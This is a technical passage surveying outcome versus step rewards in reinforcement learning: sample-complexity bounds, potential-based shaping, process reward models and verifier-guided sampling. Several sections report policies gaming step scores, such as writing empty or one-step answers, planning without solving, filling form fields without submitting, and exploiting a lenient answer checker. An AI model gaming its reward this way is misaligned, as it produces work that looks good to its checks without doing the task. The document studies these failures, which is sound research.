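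Choosing rewards and values together avoids this failure. Both reward functions fit the data, but the true one predicts 0.40 and the false one only 0.39. An optimistic learner eventually acts on the higher prediction, takes action 1 and rules out the false function. The failure occurs only if ties are broken the wrong way, and the loss here is small. But the cause is general. Fitting the reward first discards other explanations of the data before the learner can choose which to test. This matters less offline because the records can already contain both actions.

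### A hidden direction

Coverability can be very large in tasks that are easy to learn from step rewards. A learner may be able to infer the value of untried actions from the shape of the reward function, but summing the step rewards can destroy that shape.

Chen and colleagues prove this with a two-step task. The first action is a choice from a long list of unit vectors in d dimensions. It determines the next state, and the second action has no effect. One vector on the list, v, is the best choice, but the learner does not know which. Let x be the inner product of the chosen vector and v, which is larger when they point in more similar directions. The average rewards are

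step 1: [1 + x + max(0, x − b)] / 3

step 2: [1 − x] / 3

Each reward is a generalized linear function, meaning a fixed curve applied to a weighted sum of d features. The threshold b is 2/3, and the vectors on the list are far enough apart that only v gives an x above b.

Because x cancels in the total, every wrong choice gives an average total of 2/3, while v gives 7/9. A wrong vector close to v does no better on average than one pointing the opposite way, so the learner can't use totals to narrow the search. It has to try the vectors one by one, and the list can contain about 1.5^(d/2) of them, or roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ when d = 200.

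With step rewards, the second reward falls linearly as x rises. Each attempt therefore provides information about v whichever vector the learner chose, and linear regression can combine it across attempts. The learner needs on the order of d²/ε² attempts to reach a loss of ε, or 4 million for d = 200 and ε = 0.1.

This is consistent with the C_cov × H³/ε² guarantee, because every vector on the list is a separate action and coverability is at least the length of the list. Learning from outcome feedback takes few samples when there are few enough relevant states and actions to cover them all, as in a small table. It also takes few samples when all step rewards are linear in known features, because their sum is then linear too. In the hidden-direction task, the sum is not linear because it is flat except for a single spike.

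The example depends on almost exact cancellation. If the second reward cancelled only 90% of the slope in x, the total would still rise slightly as the chosen vector got closer to v. A learner could then find v with roughly 100 times as much data as the full slope requires, but the amount needed would not be exponential in d.

### Thumbs up for a high total

The form of the label can also make learning exponentially harder, even when the goal is an ordinary sum. In a second version of their problem, Du and colleagues replace each segment's sum with a thumbs up or down. The probability of a thumbs up is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the segment's total reward.

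Suppose each of 20 steps can earn up to 1 point, and the learner gets one thumbs-up or thumbs-down label per attempt. An attempt that totals 20 gets a thumbs down about two times in a billion, and one that totals 19 gets it about six times in a billion. Nearly every good attempt gets a thumbs up, so the learner cannot tell which of them is better.

The regret bound contains the factor e^(H × r_max/(2m)), where r_max is the largest reward for a step. For this task the factor is about 22,000 with one label per attempt, 12 with four labels and 1.6 with one label per step. Du and colleagues prove a lower bound with nearly the same exponent, so a better algorithm cannot remove the exponential factor. It would disappear if the rater divided the total reward by 20 before responding, but labels would then differ only slightly between attempts.

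Chatterji, Pacchiano, Bartlett and Jordan studied similar labels in 2021, but their learner maximises the probability of a positive label instead of the underlying sum of rewards, as Du and colleagues explain. The best policy can then depend on what has already happened in the attempt. For example, if an attempt has already earned a lot of reward, earning more barely raises that probability, so a risky action may not be worthwhile, even if it would be when the label is still uncertain.

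### All-or-nothing success

The all-or-nothing chain is a more extreme case. Under coin-flip data, only about one attempt in 1,048,576 succeeds and gets a 1. Every other attempt gets a 0, whether it contains one mistake or twenty.

Ren and Xie prove that any offline learner can need on the order of 2ᴴ attempts for such a goal. Their proof compares two chains with different sequences of right actions:

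1. An attempt gets the same label on both chains unless it matches one of the two sequences exactly. The chance of a match is 2/2ᴴ per attempt, so n attempts reveal which chain the learner faces with probability at most 2n/2ᴴ.
2. Take the most likely action of the learned policy at each step. If this sequence contains a mistake, the policy takes the right action at that step with probability at most 1/2. Its chance of complete success is also at most 1/2, so it loses at least 1/2.
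3. The most likely actions can match only one of the two sequences. If the data do not distinguish the chains, the learner must therefore do badly on at least one of them with probability at least 1/2.

Together, these steps give an expected loss of at least

¼ × (1 − 2n/2ᴴ)

on the harder of the two chains. To get the loss below 1/8 with H = 20, the learner needs more than 262,144 attempts.

State-action concentrability is 2 on the all-or-nothing chain, the same as on the additive chain, where 21 exact totals could be enough. On the all-or-nothing chain, a failed attempt rules out only one of 1,048,576 possible sequences, while a success reveals all 20 right actions. Letting the learner choose its own attempts barely helps, because it would still have to try about half of the sequences on average. With a tick or cross after every step, one attempt would be enough, because each step has two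 possible actions and a cross on one shows that the other is right.

Even a few intermediate labels greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. If each block of five steps had its own pass or fail label, a random attempt would have a 1 in 32 chance of passing any given block. On average, about 66 random attempts would be enough for every block to be passed at least once.

### Information lost in the label

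All-or-nothing success is one of many ways to combine step rewards into a score. Ren and Xie use two coefficients to identify combinations that a learner can handle with a polynomial number of attempts. The first, κ, measures how much information about step rewards the label loses. It is the largest value, over all pairs of candidate reward functions r and r′, of

Σₕ E[(rₕ − r′ₕ)²] / E[(R(τ; r) − R(τ; r′))²]

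R(τ; r) is the score of a whole attempt under r, and the expectations are over the data. The ratio is large when two functions differ greatly on individual steps but almost always predict the same label.

Suppose two reward functions on the all-or-nothing chain disagree about the right action at all 20 steps, and the data comes from coin flips. The numerator of the ratio is then 20. The labels differ only if the attempt matches one of the two sequences they reward, so the denominator is 2/2²⁰, which makes the ratio about 10.5 million.

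Other scores can lose even more information. If the score is the highest reward at any step, and the last step always earns the maximum, every attempt gets the same label and κ is infinite. Total reward can also hide failures in a game that ends at the first negative reward. In Ren and Xie's example, an attempt that earns 1, 1 and −1 before the game ends has the same total as one that earns 0.1 ten times.

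The number of attempts needed to recover the step rewards to a given accuracy grows in proportion to κ. But recovering them is not always necessary. On the additive chain, κ is infinite if two candidates differ only by a harmless shift of reward from one step to another, so Ren and Xie handle sums with a separate argument that gives the same bound as κ = 1. A large κ does not prove that learning is infeasible, although a small one helps to guarantee that it is feasible.

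### Information lost in the Bellman update

The second coefficient, χ, is the maximum of a ratio over all candidate rewards, values and policies. The ratio has the same numerator as κ, and its denominator is the sum over steps of the average squared difference between the Bellman targets under r and r′.

With an additive goal, both targets contain the same estimate of future value. Subtracting one target from the other cancels this estimate and leaves only the difference in reward, so χ = 1. With all-or-nothing success, the target is the step reward multiplied by the chance of completing the remaining steps, so any difference in reward is also multiplied by that chance. If every candidate value for the remaining steps is at least v_min, χ is at most 1/v_min².

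Under the coin-flipping policy, the chance of completing the last 19 steps is 2⁻¹⁹, so the limit on χ is about 2.7 × 10¹¹. Stepwise labels give the learner the rewards directly, so κ is unnecessary, but the Bellman update still shrinks differences by the same amount.

For scores between 0 and 1, a generalized version of OPAC needs at most on the order of

(κ × H² × C_sa + χ × H⁴) / ε²

attempts, leaving out logarithms and assuming that the step rewards affect the update smoothly. C_sa is the state-action concentrability of the best policy. The learner must know the rule that combines the rewards, and the Bellman target must be linear in the future value. The highest-reward score fails that last requirement. The game that stops at the first negative reward fails the smoothness requirement, because a tiny change in one reward can cancel everything after it.

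### When the data already contain successes

Choosing actions by coin flip is a poor way to collect data for a difficult task. A pretrained policy may already succeed some of the time, which changes both the labels and the value estimates. The table shows the 20-step all-or-nothing chain for policies that choose the right action with the same probability at every step. The limit on χ assumes that every candidate value for the remaining steps is at least the data-collecting policy's chance of completing them.

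| Chance of the right action per step | Average attempts per success | Limit on χ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,048,576 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.7 | 1,253 | 770,000 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 55 |
| 0.99 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Raising the chance from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers state-action concentrability only from 2 to 1.1, but it lowers trajectory concentrability from over a million to 8.2. For this goal, the data need to contain complete successes.

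The label also becomes more informative. With a chance of 0.9 per step, comparing the true reward function with any alternative gives a ratio of at most about 164, down from 10.5 million. The full κ remains enormous if the candidates include pairs of functions that both reward sequences the policy almost never produces, but those pairs matter little in practice because the first success rules out both functions. The general bound also greatly overstates the number of attempts needed here. With ε = 0.1, its χ term alone gives hundreds of millions, although one success is enough to identify every right action.

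When successes are frequent, false passes also make up a smaller share of all passes. Suppose a checker wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts. Only about one pass in 10,000 is genuine with coin-flip data, compared with about 93% of passes when the chance of success is 0.9 per step.

The advantage of a good starting policy disappears quickly as tasks get longer. A policy that is right 90% of the time at each step succeeds in 12% of attempts at a 20-step task, but less than once in a billion attempts at a 200-step task. To succeed 12% of the time with 200 steps, it would need to be right about 99% of the time at each step.

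A policy can also be accurate on average but very weak at one step. If it is right 90% of the time at each of 19 steps but only 0.1% of the time at a twentieth, it succeeds about once in 7,400 attempts. On the 19 strong steps, a learner could find the right actions without any labels by copying the policy's most common choice. On the weak step, that choice is wrong, and the outcome labels reveal the right action only in the rare successes. A tick or cross on that step would reveal it on the first attempt, which is why a learned step score could be so useful.

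## Turning outcome scores into step rewards

A learner that gets only one score per attempt can create its own step rewards. For example, it can restart several times from different points in an attempt, see how often it succeeds from each, and score each step by how much it changed the success rate. These rewards can speed up learning, but they can also change which policy is best, and training tends to exploit any errors in them.

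### Additions that cancel

Some step rewards are safe to add to any task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start with any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. At every step they add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Over three steps, the discounted additions sum to

[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + γ²[γΦ(s₄) − Φ(s₃)] = γ³Φ(s₄) − Φ(s₁)

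Each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. The potential must be zero when the attempt ends, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, which leaves only −Φ(s₁). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) expresses the result as

J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₁)]

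where J′ is the expected return with the additions. Every policy loses the same amount, so the ranking of all policies survives. All the Q-values in a state also fall by the same Φ(s), so the advantages do not change.

Additions that are not potential-based can reward the wrong behavior, and Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of step rewards to them. For example, if a robot earns 0.1 whenever it moves closer to its goal and loses nothing for moving away, it can earn more by stepping back and forth than by arriving. With a potential, stepping back cancels the gain from stepping forward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single moves around a loop can still earn a positive addition. However, no policy can raise its discounted total by looping.

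The guarantee holds even when the potential is badly wrong. In the 20-step all-or-nothing chain with the mistake flag in the state and no discounting, suppose Φ is 0.5 after a mistake and 0 before one. Unless the first mistake comes at the last step, it adds 0.5 to the reward, and the same 0.5 is subtracted when the attempt ends. The return is still 1 for a perfect attempt and 0 for any other.

Learning can be much slower, though. If the mistake comes at step 1, a one-step TD learner gets the 0.5 immediately, but the deduction comes 19 steps later. With a step size of 0.1 and estimates that start at zero, the learner needs nearly 190 attempts before its value estimate for the state after the mistake reflects half of the deduction. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that these additions have the same effect on updates as starting the learner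 with Q-values based on the potential. A bad potential therefore has the same effect as bad initial Q-values, which enough experience will correct.

The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which on this chain is 1 before any mistake and 0 after one. With this potential, a mistake immediately earns a reward of -1, and a correct action earns 0. But a designer who already knew the optimal values would not need to train the learner.

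### Advantages preserve the goal, but Q-values may not

A practical choice of potential is the value function of some policy μ. If each action leads to a known next state and there is no discounting, the reward plus the addition is r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s), which is the advantage of a under μ. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy can replace the original rewards, including in tasks with random transitions. If J_A(π) is the return of π with μ's advantages as rewards, then

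J_A(π) = J(π) − J(μ)

The last term is the same for every π, so even a terrible policy's advantages define the right goal, but they may be too small to use. On the all-or-nothing chain, the coin-flipping policy's advantage for the first right action is about one millionth. For a policy that is right 90% of the time at each step, that advantage is about 0.014, and the advantage of a mistake at the same step is −0.12.

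Many methods use Q-values as step rewards instead. Jia and colleagues prove with a two-step example that this can change which policy is best. In state a, action 0 leads to state b and action 1 leads to state c, and neither earns a reward. In b, action 0 earns 1 and action 1 earns 0. In c, action 0 earns 2/3 and action 1 earns 1/2. The policy μ takes action 0 in a and action 1 in b and c. Its Q-value for going to b is therefore 0, and its Q-value for going to c is 1/2.

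| Path | True return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| To b, then action 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| To b, then action 1 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| To c, then action 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| To c, then action 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

With Q-values as rewards, the learner goes to c and takes action 0, earning 1/3 less than the best path. The sum of Q-values counts the 1/2 that μ would earn in c twice, once in the score for step 1 and again in the 2/3 at step 2. The advantage at step 2 leaves out that 1/2, so the total is correct.

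The repeated counting gets worse as attempts get longer. A 20-step solution whose chance of success is 0.8 after every step has Q-values that sum to 16, while a 10-step solution with a chance of 0.95 after every step has a sum of 9.5. A learner that maximises the sum will favour the longer, less reliable solution. This problem comes from adding Q-values across steps, so choosing the action with the highest Q-value in a single state is still a sound way to improve on μ.

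### What estimation errors do to each score

Jia and colleagues also bound the loss when the step rewards only approximate μ's advantages. They assume that the average squared error over some data distribution is at most ε_stat, and that the learned policy is within ε_alg of the best return under the approximate rewards. Their printed bound on the true loss is 2H√C_sa × ε_stat + ε_alg, but the proof supports a different formula:

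loss ≤ 2H × √(C_sa × ε_stat) + ε_alg

The average error along a policy's path is at most the square root of the average squared error along that path. That average squared error is at most C_sa times the average squared error in the data, so ε_stat appears under the square root. The factor of 2 appears because errors in the approximate rewards can affect the estimated values of both the best policy and the learned one.

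With H = 20, a concentrability of 2 and a typical error of 0.01 per step (so ε_stat is 0.0001), the correction raises the upper bound on the loss from 0.006 to 0.57. Small errors in step scores could therefore cause a much larger loss than the printed theorem implies, although this is a worst case.

Errors cancel better if the learner rewards each step with the change in estimated state value instead of the estimate itself. Suppose it scores ten steps by generating four continuations after each, and the chance of success is always about one half. Each estimate then has a standard error of 0.25. If the estimates serve directly as Q-value rewards, the error in their sum is typically about √10 × 0.25 ≈ 0.79. If their differences serve as rewards, each has an error of about 0.35, but the intermediate estimates cancel when the rewards are added. When the true outcome replaces the last estimate,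 the total is the outcome minus the starting estimate, and the starting estimate can be the same for all attempts at a problem.

The drawback of this protection is that it leads back to ordinary outcome training with a baseline, as in PPO with λ = 1. If a learner credits a step with the sum of the differences from that step on, the credit equals the outcome minus the value estimate just before the step. To distinguish good steps from bad ones more sharply, many methods give each step only its own difference, often along with the outcome score. The step errors then no longer cancel within an attempt. They average out over many attempts if the value estimates come from fresh continuations by the current policy, but not if they come from a learned model that consistently overrates some kinds of step.

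### Choosing who finishes the attempt

People provided the best-known early step labels for language models. Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) scored steps mainly by whether they were mathematically correct or relevant. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the paper by Lightman and colleagues, introduced PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 steps that people labelled correct, neutral or incorrect. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the paper showed that step-level supervision can improve reasoning.

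Human labels are expensive, so Math-Shepherd (2023) generated them automatically. Like *VinePPO*, it samples completions of a partial solution. The share that reach the right answer becomes the step's score, which estimates its Q-value. These labels still depend on checking final answers, so they give the learner no new kind of information, but the method checks many more answers and links each one to the step where its completion started.

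*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier automatic step scores improved reinforcement learning by only 1–2% over outcome models. It argues that a step score should measure progress, meaning the change in the chance of success, and that this chance should be estimated by having a separate policy, called the prover, finish the attempts. Adding advantages from the policy in training would only make the average update larger, because a policy-gradient method already weights each step by its advantage.

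The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose a step raises the policy's chance of success from 5% to 10%. One possible prover generates K completions and succeeds if any of them is right. If each completion succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With K = 4, the step raises the prover's chance from 18.5% to 34.4%, so the step's score is 0.16 instead of 0.05. With K = 64, the chance rises only from 96% to almost 100%, and the score falls to 0.04. A very strong prover can recover from almost any step, so its scores can't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

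Setlur and colleagues trained models to predict a prover's advantages and added these scores to the outcome reward. With Gemma 2 models, reinforcement learning needed five to six times fewer samples and reached more than 6% higher accuracy than with outcome reward models. The trained policies also solved hard problems that the original policy failed to solve even with very many samples, which suggests that the step scores improved exploration as well as reducing noise. However, training the score model also takes many completions, so the saving in computation is smaller than the gain in sample efficiency.

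### Step scores from outcome labels alone

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, get step scores without completing partial solutions. They train a language model to predict outcomes but restrict the form of its score for a whole answer y:

r(y) = β × log[π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here π_φ is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model, and β sets the scale. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Adding the terms within a step gives that step's score.

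We cannot tell from totals alone whether a constant amount of reward has moved from one step to another, as discussed in the section on offline data. This formula rules out some of these shifts. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one, so the model cannot raise every token's score at one point and lower every token's score at another to compensate.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, this method outperformed a strong baseline similar to Math-Shepherd with less than 1/38 of the training data. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve it further. This supports the view that automatic labels mostly repeat information already in the outcomes, at least when outcome labels are plentiful. It does not rule out a benefit from human labels.

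*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) applies a similar idea in robotics. It trains a classifier to distinguish the states and actions of successful attempts from those of failed ones, and uses the classifier to reward progress. The paper proves that an optimal policy for these rewards is also optimal for the original outcome reward. Such a method mainly makes optimisation easier, because it uses past successes to guide the steps of later attempts.

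### Adding up correctness scores

A model trained on human labels scores whether a step looks correct, not how much it raises the chance of success. These scores are not differences in a potential, so adding them can reward harmless but useless steps. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an answer to a problem about rotating a complex number. The answer has three planning steps and six solution steps, with the first error at step 5.

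| Step | Model's score | Credit with a sum | Credit with a soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

With the usual sum, each step gets its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The answer as a whole earns +2.54 even though it is wrong. Training makes the planning steps more likely and the flawed solution steps less likely, so a policy can improve its score by planning without solving the problem.

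Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get zero. In practice, PURE uses a soft version that gives each score r a weight proportional to e^(−r/T), so low scores get the most weight. The last column uses T = 1. Every step now gets negative credit, and the first error gets the most.

Scoring an answer by its lowest step reward instead of the sum of its step rewards changes the goal, because good steps can no longer make up for a bad one. This is closer to the all-or-nothing chain, and to mathematics, where one error can invalidate a solution.

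In training runs on three Qwen2.5 models, the sum caused collapse almost from the start, while the minimum matched training on automatically checked answers with about 30% as many training steps. The sum and the minimum used the same score model, so the difference between them comes from exploitation, not better information. The minimum's faster learning compared with answer checks is harder to interpret, because the score model had learned from the human labels in PRM800K and the policy therefore got extra information as well as more frequent rewards.

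Combining the step scores with answer checks on 10% of the problems gave the best result, an average accuracy of 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks with the stronger 7-billion-parameter model. The answer checks reduced the exploitation but did not prevent every failure. Some runs collapsed within five updates when the answer checker accepted long, repetitive answers as correct, so outcome rewards are also vulnerable when the check is flawed.

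### How training exploits step scores

Policies exploit step scores in several ways. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes policies learning to write empty or nonsensical answers that the score model rated highly. Another policy wrote a single reasoning step and stopped. A different reward model eliminated the trivial answers, but the policy then put its entire solution into one long step.

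*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trains video-editing agents with GRPO, which compares answers within a group, and adds a step score. When the weight of the step score was fixed, the step reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a result, and it ended up worse than an agent trained only on outcomes on all but one type of task. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem, which suggests that the step scores helped early on but became harmful once the policy had learned to exploit them.

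*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in training, describes a similar failure in web agents that earned separate rewards for filling in form fields and kept filling them without ever submitting the form. Rewarding those steps only after a successful submission prevents this, but an agent that has never succeeded then gets no reward to learn from.

### Measuring progress with the known answer

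Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO-VPS*, measure progress with neither a separate score model nor extra completions. They divide an answer into segments at points where the model is uncertain about the next token. At the end of each segment, they calculate the probability that the model would give the correct final answer if it had to answer immediately. The change in this probability, ΔC, is the segment's score. Each segment gets the credit

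A + 1.2 × ΔC

where A is the answer's outcome reward minus the group average. The calculation needs one extra pass of the model over each answer. If every answer in a group fails, A is zero, but ΔC can still distinguish the segments that brought the model closer to the correct answer.

The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math.

| Training method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
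|---|---|---|
| GRPO with outcomes only | 41.0% | 51.2% |
| GRPO with a learned step-score model | 40.7% | 52.0% |
| S-GRPO, which stops answers early to score segments | 39.1% | 49.6% |
| GRPO-VPS | 43.6% | 52.3% |

GRPO-VPS also shortened answers by 11–14% compared with GRPO. The gains are modest and uneven. On the smaller model, accuracy rose by 8.1 points on the AMC23 test but fell by 3.3 points on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The results are averages over repeated answers, not separate training runs, so they do not show how much the gain would vary if training were repeated.

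In an ablation on MATH, accuracy was 72.0% with both signals, 68.8% with outcomes alone and 50.1% with step scores alone, so the step scores do not replace the outcome. Both signals use the same correct answer, so most of the improvement probably comes from easier optimisation. Wang and colleagues also compared their scores with the human labels in PRM800K. Across five models, 74–77% of the steps that the method marked as good were also labelled good (its precision). The scores therefore carry information about steps, but many are wrong.

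### Comparisons at equal computation

Many studies compare methods after the same number of training updates, which doesn't account for the time and tokens used to score steps. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared methods at the same number of generated tokens and at the same training time. The project, which also tested ways to choose training problems, included 1,668 runs on six models with up to 4 billion parameters.

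The main version of the step-reward method cut each answer at five points and generated four continuations from each point. Each segment's score was the change in success rate from one cut to the next. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the continuations accounted for 91% of generated tokens. With the same token budget, this method made 50 updates, while outcome-only GRPO made 584.

The step reward led by 1.5 points after equal numbers of updates, so it did improve each update, but it fell far behind when compute was equal. The table gives accuracy relative to outcome-only GRPO and includes two critics fitted to the model's internal state, which need no continuations.

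| Source of the step score | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.9 points | −7.8 points |
| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 points | −5.1 points |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 points | −2.2 points |
| Critic, change in predicted value | −0.4 points | −1.2 points |
| Critic, used as a baseline | +0.7 points | −0.7 points |

The gap is smaller at equal training time because a computer can generate many continuations in parallel and does not train on them. The randomness in the continuations' results contributed only about 4% of the average squared size of the update, so extra continuations removed little noise. Using fewer helped because it left more tokens for new answers.

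Singh and colleagues also ran four methods with step rewards for as long as outcome-only GRPO needed to use its token budget, and none did better than GRPO. The two closest were a method adapted from *VinePPO* and one that used a single continuation per cut. Both trailed by 1.1 points, although the difference was not statistically significant for the single-continuation method.

A step reward can be informative and still lower accuracy if it gets too much weight. In a separate experiment with equal numbers of updates, a small weight on the step reward made little difference, and a large weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. The part of the update that only a step reward can provide still pointed almost exactly in the direction that should have improved accuracy. But the policy had become much more random and had moved far from where it started, which is consistent with over-optimising the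 step reward.

These results come mainly from small models and short answers to mathematics problems. In the basic setup, answers could have at most 380 tokens, and 73% of the initial ones hit that limit, so part of the training taught the models to finish within it. *VinePPO*, by contrast, supports using continuations. With nine at each reasoning step and models already fine-tuned for the task, it beat GRPO and reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. The *FOCUS* results described earlier also favour continuations, when the learner generates them only where they should help most. Continuations may therefore be worthwhile when each one takes little compute relative to a new attempt, or when the learner needs them at only a few points.

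The same budget can also go towards choosing better problems. Singh and colleagues trained on problems whose predicted chance of success was closest to one half, which raised accuracy by 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B at equal tokens. Raising the initial learning rate of ordinary GRPO brought it within half a point of these results. A small gain from step rewards could likewise disappear if the baseline were better tuned.

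### Whether outcomes are enough

The developers of DeepSeek-R1 trained it mainly with outcome rewards and listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts, as Cheng and colleagues note. Results from Yuan and colleagues and from Singh and colleagues also suggest that outcome rewards can be enough when a program can check answers with little compute and the policy already succeeds some of the time. Jia and colleagues' theorem on offline data supports this in theory, but mainly for tasks with compact states.

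Supporters of step labels reply that a final answer reveals little about the reasoning behind it. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) argues that models trained only on outcomes can learn shortcuts, such as memorised patterns. It also warns that step rewards can make training unstable and encourage unnecessarily long reasoning. The reduction in samples that Setlur and colleagues achieved is the best evidence here that good step scores can help a policy find answers it would otherwise miss.

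Papers disagree about which reward is easier to exploit because they compare different things. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes process reward models as harder to exploit than outcome reward models, which are also learned. *VeriGate* (2026) describes process reward models as vulnerable and outcome rewards as hard to exploit, but its outcome rewards come from a trustworthy answer check. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, but it requires step scores to be differences in a potential. The *Guide* treats process reward models as an application of this shaping, although scores for correctness usually aren't such differences.

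Several recent methods combine the two rewards, using outcomes to constrain the step scores. *VeriGate* is one example. Another, *PRPO* (2026), shifts an answer's step scores up or down according to its outcome. Steps in a failed answer then score lower on average, but the better steps still score higher than the others.

Human step labels can also supply information that outcomes lack. An answer check gives the same reward to a sound solution and to one that reaches the right answer through two errors that cancel. Sampling more completions will not reliably expose the faulty solution, because the model may still reach the right answer after the first error. A designer who wants sound reasoning as well as correct answers therefore needs labels that assess the steps themselves.

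## Errors in step scores that guide generation

Step scores can also improve a language model's answers without further training of the model. As the model generates text, a process verifier, which is a second model that scores partial answers, influences each choice. Errors in the scores don't change the language model, but they can lead to worse choices at every step.

### Filtering whole answers or steering each step

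Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, treat this as a sampling problem. A program can check whether a finished answer passes, and the sampler should produce passing answers in the same proportions as the fixed base model. If the base model writes one passing answer twice as often as another, the sampler should too. This preserves variety, unlike a search for the single best answer.

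The simplest method is to sample whole answers from the base model until one passes. This gives exactly the target distribution and needs no process verifier. The number of attempts grows with sequence-level coverage, the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the target to its probability under the base model. This is the same quantity as trajectory concentrability, but here it measures computing time.

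The other method steers each step. It picks the next token with probability proportional to

(base model's probability of the token) × V(text so far plus that token)

where V is the base model's chance of passing from that point. With exact values, this method also gives exactly the right distribution. Its cost per step follows action-level coverage, which is the same kind of ratio for one token given the text before it.

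Generation can take far less computation with step scores than without them. If the base model chooses between two actions with equal probability at each step of the 20-step all-or-nothing chain, sequence-level coverage is 2²⁰, or about a million. Action-level coverage is only 2, so steering takes about two tries per step, or 40 in total. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that in the worst case, any method without step scores needs computation proportional to sequence-level coverage.

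### A small error repeated 400 times

In practice, the verifier only approximates V, usually because it learned from sampled completions. Rohatgi and colleagues show the effect with a base model that writes H letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c. An answer passes if it contains no c, so the target picks a or b with equal probability at every step. Suppose the estimate of V is exact except when the latest letter is a, in which case it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε. The steered sampler then picks a with probability

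(1 + ε) / (2 + ε)

With ε = 0.05, each letter is an a with probability 51.2% instead of 50%. In an answer of H = 400 letters, the average number of a's rises from 200 to about 205, with a standard deviation of 10. The shift grows in proportion to H but the standard deviation grows only as √H, so the output drifts from the target by an amount of order ε√H, which equals 1 here.

The usual measure of this drift is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance is about 0.19 for 400 letters and 0.78 for 10,000.

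Every answer still passes, because the estimate is zero after a c, so the error doesn't matter in this example to someone who needs only one valid answer. But it distorts how often each answer appears, and the distortion can be severe when ε is large. With ε = 1, a 400-letter answer containing 200 a's appears about 17 billion times less often than it should, and at least half of the target's answers contain 200 a's or fewer.

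### Why consistent estimates do not drift

The probability that the steered sampler writes a particular answer is a product with one factor per step:

(base model's probability of the token) × (estimate after the token) / (average estimate over all possible next tokens)

Estimates are called consistent if the estimate for every partial text equals the average estimate one token later, with each possible next token weighted by its probability under the base model. When the factors for each token are multiplied together, the estimate after one token then cancels the denominator of the next factor. This leaves only the base model's probability of the whole answer, the estimate for the finished answer and a constant. Consistent estimates are the exact values for some outcome score, though that score may be the wrong one.

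The estimates in the three-letter example are inconsistent. After an a, the estimate is 5% too high, but the average estimate one letter later is only 2.5% too high. After a b, the estimate is exact, but the average estimate one letter later is again 2.5% too high. These mismatches are multiplicative Bellman errors, and they accumulate over the answer.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if consistent estimates are always within a factor κ of the true values, the total variation distance is at most √(2 ln κ). For κ = 1.05, this bound is 0.31 at any length. Without consistency, their bound is H times larger for H steps, so for κ = 1.05 it gives no information beyond three steps.

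A verifier can be consistent without being accurate. One that scores every text as 1 is perfectly consistent, because 1 is the exact value when every answer passes, but it leaves the base model's behaviour unchanged. Consistency stops errors from growing with length, but the outcome score being followed can still be far from the right one if the verifier is inaccurate.

A verifier fitted by regression is not guaranteed to be consistent, but scores based on the ratio of two language models' probabilities, like those of Yuan and colleagues, are consistent by construction. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this consistency may explain earlier evidence that such scores guide the choice of individual tokens better than directly fitted values.

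### A signal that comes one step late

A second example has a much larger error. The base model writes a string of random zeros and ones, and the target raises the probability of each 1 to about 73%. The verifier gives every partial string the value that was correct one step earlier. Its estimates are always within a factor of two of the true values, but they do not depend on the newest digit, so the steered sampler writes ones only half the time.

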